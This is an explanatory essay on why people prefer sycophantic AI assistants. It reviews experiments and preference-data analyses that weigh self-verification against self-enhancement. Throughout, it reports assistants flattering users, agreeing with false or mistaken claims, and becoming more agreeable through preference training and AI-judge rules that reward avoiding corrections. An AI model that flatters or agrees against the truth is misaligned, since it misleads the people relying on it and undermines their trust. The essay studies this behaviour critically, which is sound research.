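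Rathje and colleagues also found that validation explained why people enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots, while a one-sided selection of facts explained why they became more certain of their opinions. This resembles the division between feelings and beliefs in the crossfire experiment. The finding suggests that a model that stopped validating people could lose much of its appeal, even if it still gave them one-sided evidence. But people could enjoy validation either because it flatters them or because it confirms what they think.

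### Is feeling understood a form of self-verification?

Feeling understood roughly means feeling that someone else sees you as you see yourself. This sounds like self-verification, and if it is, a majority of Ibrahim and colleagues' 500 participants may have been choosing confirmation of how they saw themselves over information. It could equally be self-enhancement, because the assistant that made people feel understood also told them they were right.

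The ratings of support slightly favour self-enhancement, since the affirming assistant's advantage was greatest for validation and recognition of people's strengths. People with a low opinion of themselves might well enjoy praise for their strengths, but they would not feel accurately seen. However, the researchers did not report how such people reacted, and for everyone else, recognition of their strengths also confirms their view of themselves.

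In the three-week experiment, users of the affirming assistant became almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of the affirming assistant's effect on this preference, the perceived helpfulness of the conversations for 48%, and good mood for 34%. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. Certainty did not explain the effect, although we might expect it to if, as Swann argues, people want confirmation because it makes the world more predictable. However, the researchers measured how sure people were of their perspective on a dilemma, and someone can be unsure whether to leave a job while being quite sure what kind of person she is.

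The best examples of self-verification come from what users say about their identity. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of why LGBTQ+ people do or don't use chatbots for personal advice, one participant would turn to a chatbot for affirmation about identifying as a trans man. He said that looking for it elsewhere can be long and disheartening, and that even the LGBTQ community can be transphobic. Agreement that someone is a man isn't praise, but he may want it because it matches a firm self-view that other people dispute, as self-verification theory predicts. It may also make him feel better about himself, so this example doesn't clearly separate self-verification from self-enhancement either.

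Users of AI companions describe something similar in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026). One had become more confident but couldn't say whether this came from the "raw affirmation that AI is so prone to give" or from working through psychological problems. Another valued putting feelings about identity and ethics into words, and came away with a clearer sense of "this is how I identify". That user seems to have been working out a self-view, which is closer to self-assessment than to confirming an existing belief.

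Some people want less affirmation. Participants in *I had nobody to turn to* complained that chatbots were "pandering" or "too pro-me", and one worried about an assistant "never questioning your own behavior and patterns". They sound like people who want to assess or improve themselves. But participants who welcomed validation tended to be more favourable to AI in general, so some of the complaints may reflect a broader dislike of chatbots.

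An experiment could test what makes people feel understood by an assistant. Suppose the writer is convinced that she treated a friend badly. One assistant tells her that she did nothing wrong, another agrees that she behaved badly, and a third says that she seems to feel guilty and asks what happened, without judging her conduct. She should feel better understood by the second than by the first if the feeling depends on verification, and the reverse if it depends on enhancement. If she feels most understood by the third, the feeling may depend more on attention than on any judgment of her conduct, and an assistant could provide it without sycophancy.

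### Disagreement about policy

Disagreement about an opinion is less personal than criticism of someone's conduct, but people also rate an assistant lower for it, or at least for the manner that comes with it. Naveed and Fain compared four versions of one AI model. They told one to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, one to be gently supportive, and one to agree even at the expense of accuracy. The fourth had no special instructions, so it showed the model's default behaviour.

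The instructions worked. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended with the right answer on 81.9% of questions, the default on 59.6%, the gently supportive one on 44.7% and the openly sycophantic one on 8.7%. On ordinary questions without pressure, all four were about equally accurate.

The researchers then assigned each of 200 people to one version and had them discuss stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version scored 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the openly sycophantic one. It also scored lower than the default on satisfaction (3.76 versus 4.41) and trust (3.73 versus 4.26). Neither sycophantic version did reliably better than the default on any of these measures.

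People did not change their minds more often with one version than with another, but the accuracy-first version may have left more of them in doubt. Confidence fell in 13.9% of its discussions, compared with 3.6% of the default's. Someone who wants well-founded opinions might be grateful for that doubt, but this group gave lower ratings on average.

Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed both agreement and style, so they can't separate the effects of the two. The ratings therefore don't establish that people want their views confirmed. An assistant can disagree warmly, but the accuracy-first version may have been cold. Its low ratings for respect in particular suggest that manner mattered.

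The motives also apply only loosely to opinions. The opinion that governments should ban plastic bags is not a self-view, and someone can want others to agree with it without seeking confirmation of anything about herself. Disagreement may still threaten her view of herself as a sensible person. To test this, researchers would need to ask people to rate their own judgement and see whether those who rate it low mind disagreement less.

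### Feedback on people's own writing

Naveed and Fain's other experiment was about work. They asked 198 people to write two emails, one complaining to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. Participants wrote a first draft unaided, asked their version of the assistant for feedback at least twice, and then revised the draft themselves. The assistant could suggest changes, such as to tone and organization, but could not rewrite the email.

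People who used the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, compared with seven to nine for the others. Only the difference from the gently supportive version was statistically reliable. All four groups improved, by an average of 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 5. After adjusting for the first drafts, the researchers found no detectable difference in the quality of the final emails between groups. Another AI model graded the emails without knowing which assistant each person had used.

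Frank feedback could still be more useful than flattery. The results are compatible with the accuracy-first version outperforming the default by up to about 0.18 points, which is more than half the average improvement. A short complaint about headphones may also leave little room for advice to help, and a writer revising a play could gain much more from the same frankness.

The experiment also doesn't show which feedback on their own work people liked best, because Naveed and Fain report ratings of respect, trust and satisfaction only for the policy discussions. We therefore can't assume that people revising their emails resented the accuracy-first assistant as much as people discussing plastic bags did, especially since the wish to improve should be strong during revision.

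A small survey suggests that people can find AI feedback useful without finding it pleasant or well judged. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) asked 51 academics about a tool that commented on their peer reviews of other people's papers. They found its feedback relevant and easy to act on, and said it prompted them to reflect and revise. But they rated its constructiveness at an average of 3.88 out of 7, close to neutral, and 27.5% agreed that some of it was inappropriate. The survey didn't compare the tool with a flattering version, so it can't show whether they would have preferred praise.

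In one of their tests without human participants, which is relevant to self-verification, Naveed and Fain compared the assistant's feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems with and without a remark from the user about the text. The figures below show how often the remark made the feedback more positive, excluding pairs of responses where it made no difference.

| User's remark | Accuracy-first version | Default version |
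|---|---|---|
| "I really like" the text | 65.2% | 94.7% |
| "I wrote" the text | 64.4% | 79.5% |
| "I really dislike" the text | 7.1% | 2.2% |

When a user said she disliked a text, the default version gave less positive feedback in almost 98% of these pairs. Its feedback evidently followed users' low opinions as readily as their high ones. A self-critical writer might therefore get an assistant to agree that her story is bad just by saying that it is.

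She would also be telling the assistant that she wrote the story, which shifts the feedback in the opposite direction. The test did not combine the two remarks, so it doesn't show whether the assistant would reassure her or agree with her. The results also weren't rated by anyone who disliked their own work. If models often agree with people who criticize their own work but reassure people who criticize their own conduct, as in Cheng and colleagues' example, feedback on work could satisfy a desire for self-verification, while feedback on conduct could satisfy a desire for self-enhancement.

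### Can an assistant be too flattering?

Naveed and Fain's sycophantic versions had no reliable advantage over the default, and a larger experiment found that extra sycophancy can slightly reduce an assistant's appeal. In that experiment, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,510 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including how much money to share with a stranger, how to invest, and how to forecast a company's earnings. Participants said which way they were leaning before each decision. Before most decisions, they also chatted for about three minutes with either a default assistant or one meant to make them feel confident in their leaning.

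The default assistant was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. People rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later decision, a choice the researchers carried out for a few participants. These differences are tiny, much smaller than the preference for a newer model over an older one. But if people wanted as much validation as possible, they should have preferred the more sycophantic version.

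Most of the decisions revealed little about the person making them, so the experiment is a poor test of self-enhancement. Its results fit better with the idea that people want accuracy when making decisions. Participants were more eager to consult the AI about complex problems and problems with a correct answer than about moral ones, and they most wanted to chat about the decisions on which they later found it useful. The default assistant also moved people away from their initial leanings on average, even though it was biased towards those leanings. People who find such a conversation useful may do so because it raised considerations they had overlooked.

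Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants what they disliked about AI. The conversations affected the decisions of those who named sycophancy or flattery about as much as anyone else's. But this analysis compared decisions, not ratings, so people who worry about flattery may still enjoy it less and rate flattering assistants lower.

People can recognize flattery when researchers ask about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots more than two standard deviations above less sycophantic ones on a measure of sycophancy. Yet Cheng and colleagues' participants called an affirming assistant fair, and Rathje and colleagues' participants thought sycophantic chatbots were unbiased. Perhaps a question about sycophancy makes people look for it. If so, asking that question before asking for an overall rating might reduce a flattering assistant's advantage,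 much as asking about accuracy first reduced the flattering evaluators' advantage in the crossfire experiment.

Ibrahim and colleagues found a clear preference for affirmation because they compared an affirming assistant with one that gave no affirmation. Naveed and Fain compared extra affirmation with a default that already gave plenty, as did Conlon and Schwardmann. Together, the results suggest that people like some affirmation but soon have enough.

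Self-enhancement could produce this pattern if each further compliment gives less pleasure than the one before. Self-verification could also produce it, because praise can exceed even a favourable self-view. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by giving several levels of praise to people with different self-views. If self-verification matters, people who think more highly of themselves should prefer more praise. If only self-enhancement matters, people with low opinions of themselves should want as much praise as everyone else.

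### Looking for users who blame themselves

Cheng and colleagues' third experiment may already contain a rough version of the missing test. The researchers first asked participants to describe an ambiguous conflict of their own and their perspective on it. Some participants presumably admitted that they had behaved badly, in which case the critical assistant would have agreed with their self-criticism and the affirming one would have contradicted it.

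Researchers could therefore sort participants by what they wrote before the assistant's first reply and compare the ratings. Replies that took people's side were rated 0.46 points higher in quality on average, and the table shows how this could happen. If 80% of participants defended their conduct and 20% blamed themselves, the average effect would be 0.8 × (E + V) + 0.2 × (E − V), or E + 0.6V, where E is again the effect of enhancement and V the effect of verification.

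| Motive | Effect among those who defended themselves | Effect among those who blamed themselves | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancement only | +0.46 | +0.46 | +0.46 |
| Verification only | +0.77 | −0.77 | +0.46 |
| Both equally | +0.58 | 0.00 | +0.46 |

With 800 participants, this comparison could be informative. The published margin of error suggests that the difference between the two groups' effects would have a standard error of about 0.25. Verification alone would produce a difference of about 1.5 points, which would be easy to detect. An equal mixture would produce a difference of about 0.6, which the analysis would have a reasonable chance of detecting.

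Even a clear result would need careful interpretation. Some people who blame themselves hope to be told they are not at fault. Few are likely to have thought their conduct as unacceptable as the critical assistant said it was, so even people who wanted their self-view confirmed might dislike its replies as too harsh. And someone who regrets one quarrel may be quite sure that she is a kind person, and reassurance would then confirm her more important belief.

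A new experiment could avoid these problems by first measuring people's self-views privately. One assistant could then criticize people just as harshly as they criticized themselves, while another praised them.

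## Do the ratings used to train AI come from people judging answers about themselves?

Some ratings come from people judging answers about themselves, but many don't. Suppose the writer asks an assistant whether her dialogue is good, and it produces two replies. She might choose between them herself. The developer might instead pay a rater to choose, asking him to imagine that he wrote the message. Or the developer might show the exchange to an outside rater, who judges it as a stranger's conversation.

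Only the writer has a view of her own dialogue to protect or confirm. The rater who imagines being her has to guess what she would like. If he assumes that everyone enjoys praise, he will choose praise even if she would rather hear that she is right about her faults. The outside rater can ignore her wishes and judge which reply is more accurate.

Users who rate replies to their own messages often aren't judging answers about themselves either. Someone who asks which country grows the most rice, for example, learns nothing about himself from the answer.

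Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied three preference datasets that differ in who does the rating. On Chatbot Arena, an open website, users send a message and vote between replies, usually from two different models. The researchers say that crowdworkers for HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the requests themselves. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four replies.

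The study covered only conversations in which the user made some claim. Users' beliefs about themselves came up in 10% of these on Chatbot Arena, 13% in HH-RLHF and 37% in Community Alignment. Their actions, plans or work came up in 64%, 48% and 69%. So self-motives could affect ratings of many conversations, at least on Chatbot Arena, but much of the data is about other things.

### The early evidence that raters favour agreement

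Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then used a logistic model to estimate how much each feature changes the probability that a person prefers a reply. When two replies match on every other feature, a single feature raises that probability from 50% to about 56% at most.

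Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which reply raters chose, though not always the best. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful replies. The evidence that they favoured agreement is fairly good, because the 23 features together predicted 71% of new choices correctly, about as well as a large preference model trained to predict such choices. But the beliefs could be about anything, so the result doesn't show that raters wanted to confirm anyone's self-view.

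Training can amplify even a small preference for agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that a preference model can learn from biased comparisons that agreement is good, and that training an assistant to score well on that model can then make it agree with false claims more often. Suppose an assistant agrees with a false claim 40% of the time, and agreement has a weight of 0.24 in the predicted rating. In a standard account of this training, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of e^(0.24/β), where β is smaller when the developer pushes harder for high predicted ratings. After training, the assistant would agree 46% of the time if β is 1, and 88% of the time if β is 0.1.

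In practice, a reward for truthfulness can offset this. Sharma and colleagues found that two forms of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, an Anthropic model: biased feedback on users' texts and repetition of users' mistakes. But when they used Claude 2's preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier model, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes and agreed with users' wrong answers less often.

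The same paper includes an experiment with outside raters. For each of 266 misconceptions, the researchers wrote a message in which a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. Crowdworkers, rather than the user, then chose between a reply that agreed persuasively and one that explained the mistake. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false.

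Self-motives can't easily explain why these raters sometimes rewarded agreement. The raters could not look anything up, and the researchers had selected each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts, so some raters probably just found those replies convincing. To measure what self-motives add, the researchers would also have needed ratings from people who held the misconceptions.

### How much more agreeable are the preferred replies?

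Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI grader score every reply for agreeableness, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. Their margin is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable. A margin of zero means the more agreeable reply was preferred as often as the less agreeable one. The last column of the table leaves out ties.

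| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin (points) | More agreeable reply won, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

When one reply was more agreeable than the other, people chose it equally often on Chatbot Arena, where users judge replies to their own messages, and in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers imagined that they were the user. If self-motives were the main reason for preferring agreement, we would expect a stronger preference on Chatbot Arena. The margin for HH-RLHF is higher only because it has fewer ties, and this order isn't reliable, since with two other AI graders the margin for Chatbot Arena was equal or larger.

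A preference for agreement is also not necessarily a preference for sycophancy. If the writer correctly says that her story is too long, she has good reason to prefer a reply that agrees. The researchers therefore sorted the comparisons by what the user had claimed and whether the claim was justified. The table shows some of the margins in percentage points.

| User's claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
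|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +11.5 | +15.1 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or other people | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or other people | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's actions or work | +7.9 | +8.6 | −1.5 |
| Unsupported, about what the user is like | Too few cases | Too few cases | −7.7 |

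The difference in the row for invalid moral claims looks most like an effect of self-motives. Users on Chatbot Arena strongly preferred replies that endorsed their mistaken judgements, while crowdworkers playing the user barely preferred them. Someone describing her own quarrel has more reason to want support than someone pretending to be her.

The rest of the table fits this explanation less well. Self-motives should also make people want agreement about their own actions and work, but Chatbot Arena's margins for these are slightly smaller than HH-RLHF's. The difference for invalid moral claims may also be partly chance. The researchers report a margin for any group of more than 100 comparisons. If both groups were about that small and half their pairs were ties, the standard error of the difference would be about 10 points. The observed difference of 20 points is by far the largest between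 these two datasets in the table, so it is the most likely to be exaggerated.

Two other results may reflect a difference between real and imagined users. When mistaken agreement could do serious harm, the overall margin was higher on Chatbot Arena (16.3, against 7.8 when it could do little harm) but lower in HH-RLHF (2.9, against 12.5). Perhaps people want reassurance most when a lot depends on their being right, while raters who have nothing at stake can see the danger of mistaken agreement.

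The other result concerns users who seemed defensive or eager for validation and made claims about their own experience that nobody else could check. For them, the margin was 17.2 on Chatbot Arena and 5.6 in HH-RLHF. But accuracy could explain this difference. A user knows whether her boss shouted at her, so she may reward a reply that accepts her true account, while an imagined user can only guess whether it is true.

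Some of the overall preference for agreement is also a dislike of unwarranted criticism, which is different from wanting flattery. On Chatbot Arena, preferred replies were 2.0 percentage points more likely than the others to agree when they should not have, and 4.1 points less likely to challenge a user who was right. In HH-RLHF, the differences were 2.3 and 2.5 points.

### Why comparing the datasets doesn't isolate self-judgement

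The datasets differ in many ways besides whose messages people rated. Chatbot Arena has more invalid claims than HH-RLHF, and more users who seemed to want validation. Community Alignment has more claims about morals and about the users themselves. Its annotators also chose among four replies, and far more of its comparisons ended in ties. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these annotators may have been thinking more explicitly about values. Language probably doesn't explain their weak preference, since the margin was only 0.7 points in the English part of Community Alignment.

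Sorting by type of claim removes only some of these differences. A mistaken moral claim might be about a friend's wedding in Chatbot Arena and about how to punish criminals in HH-RLHF. The replies differ too. If one dataset mostly pairs polite corrections with rude ones, and the other mostly pairs polite corrections with warm agreement, the same person could produce different margins in each.

To isolate the effect of judging answers about oneself, researchers would need to give the same replies to different raters. The writer could choose between two replies about her dialogue, a second person could choose while imagining that he wrote the message, and a third as an outsider. If self-motives matter, the writer's opinion of her dialogue should predict her own choices but not the outsider's, even after allowing for how good the dialogue is.

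People may prefer affirmation even when they only imagine being in a quarrel. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* favoured affirmation at least as strongly in imagined quarrels as in their own.

### Agreement can be unflattering

The most relevant row in the table covers unsupported claims about what the user is like. It has a margin only for Community Alignment, and that margin is negative. Among American annotators, the margin for contested claims of this kind was lower, at −14.2. That figure comes from 267 comparisons but only about 89 choices, because each choice among four replies produces three comparisons.

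It would be easy to conclude that these annotators disliked flattery, but the category includes both inflated and diminished self-beliefs. If a user writes that she will never produce a decent line, a reply that she is too hard on herself counts as a challenge, although it is the flattering one. What raters prefer should depend on what they want:

| What the rater wants | Reply to an unsupported boast | Reply to unsupported self-criticism |
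|---|---|---|
| To feel good about herself | Agreement | Disagreement |
| To have her self-view confirmed | Agreement | Agreement |
| The truth | Disagreement | Disagreement |
| To be kind to a stranger | Agreement | Disagreement |

A negative margin could therefore mean that raters wanted the truth, or that many users criticized themselves and raters preferred to see them reassured. A general wish for self-verification would instead make the margin positive, though that wish could affect only annotators who were judging replies about themselves.

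Separating boasts from self-criticism would make the preference data much more informative, and an AI grader could probably do it. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, had GPT-4o label statements from an advice forum as positive, neutral or negative about the speaker. They used the labels to build a test for AI models, but the same procedure could sort these data.

Cheng and colleagues analysed preference data differently, by measuring three forms of social sycophancy: comforting users by validating their feelings, giving vague guidance instead of a clear answer, and accepting users' assumptions without question. They used 1,445 requests for personal advice from three datasets, plus 10,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF.

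In the advice data, 38% of preferred replies validated the user's feelings, compared with 33% of the others. Preferred replies were also slightly vaguer (58% versus 54%), but no more likely to accept the user's assumptions (18% versus 19%). These requests are much closer to self-judgement than those in most preference data, and self-enhancement predicts the preference for comfort. But this preference is small, and many of the requests may have deserved a sympathetic answer. The vagueness counts slightly against self-assessment, since someone who wants to assess herself accurately should prefer a clear verdict.

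The results for HH-RLHF are harder to interpret. Preferred replies were vaguer overall (47% versus 41%), but only because of the half of the data meant to make assistants harmless (49% versus 31%). In the half meant to make them helpful, preferred replies were less vague (45% versus 51%) and no more comforting, but they accepted the user's assumptions much more often (79% versus 60%). Raters may consider it helpful to answer the question a user asked, even if its premise is doubtful.

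### Choosing praise for somebody else

Raters may favour flattery out of kindness even when the answer isn't about them. Shen, Earl and Albarracin (2025), in *Enhancing Others Through Information Selection*, studied such kindness in seven experiments with 3,117 people. In the first, each participant was paired online with a fictitious partner who had supposedly taken a new personality test. Some partners wrote that they had done well and thought it a good test, and others that they had done badly and thought it worthless. The participant then chose which of eight articles the partner should read. Half the articles defended the test and half attacked it.

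People tended to choose articles that would make their partner feel better. They chose articles that defended the test if he had done well and articles that attacked it if he had done badly. As in Wyer and Frey's experiment, a bad result led to doubts about the test, but here the doubts came from a stranger. The bias appeared even when participants knew nothing else about their partner, but disappeared when he had given offensive answers to some questions about himself. In later experiments, the bias persisted when participants had objective information about whether the test was valid.

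In the early experiments, partners always held the flattering opinion of the test, so participants might have been trying to agree with them rather than flatter them. But the bias remained in an experiment where partners did not hold such opinions. This matters for self-verification because, if raters of AI answers behave similarly, they will choose praise even for people who doubt themselves. A writer who wants agreement with her self-criticism would then have little influence on an assistant trained mostly on other people's ratings.

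Kindness may affect raters less than it affected these participants, who thought their partner would read what they chose. A paid rater may have no reason to think the user will ever see the reply he prefers. Instructions could also reduce the bias, which faded when Shen and colleagues gave participants the goal of providing accurate information. Such instructions might work less well on users judging replies about themselves, if they believe the flattery.

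### Flattery from other sources

Users who click thumbs-up are rating replies to their own messages, so their clicks are closer to self-judgement than most paid annotators' ratings are. The clicks are also quick, which should favour replies that praise the user. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Even if users' clicks encouraged the flattery, they would not show whether users wanted praise or confirmation.

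An assistant can also become sycophantic before developers use any preference data. Developers usually train a model first to predict ordinary text, then to imitate example answers, and finally to produce answers that people prefer. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. On the test from *ELEPHANT*, the models' average sycophancy score was 47% after the first stage, 78% after training on example answers, and 79% after preference training.

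Across three tests of sycophancy, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. This is hard to reconcile with the statement in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that sycophancy often increases after preference training. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. Ratings could also have affected the models indirectly, if assistants trained on people's preferences wrote some of the example answers.

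Some ratings come from AI models rather than people. Claude 2's developers, for example, used human judgements of helpfulness but AI judgements of harmlessness. An AI judge's instructions can lead it to reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. One set of rules rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

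They then trained a small model on the verdicts of an AI judge that followed these rules. For 20 values chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, the model wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time when the rules promoted the value and 36.9% when they promoted its opposite. For 20 values chosen at random, promoting the value sometimes raised this rate and sometimes lowered it. A rater's wish to feel good or to confirm a self-view cannot explain the modest increase for the first 20 values.

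Assistants also adapt to individual users after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before a message, 14 models wrongly agreed 7.0 percentage points more often on average. The rate rose for every model, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. The profiles and messages were artificial, so the effect on real users may be smaller. But if a profile recorded that the writer considers her dialogue hopeless, an assistant might agree with her even though its raters had mostly rewarded praise.
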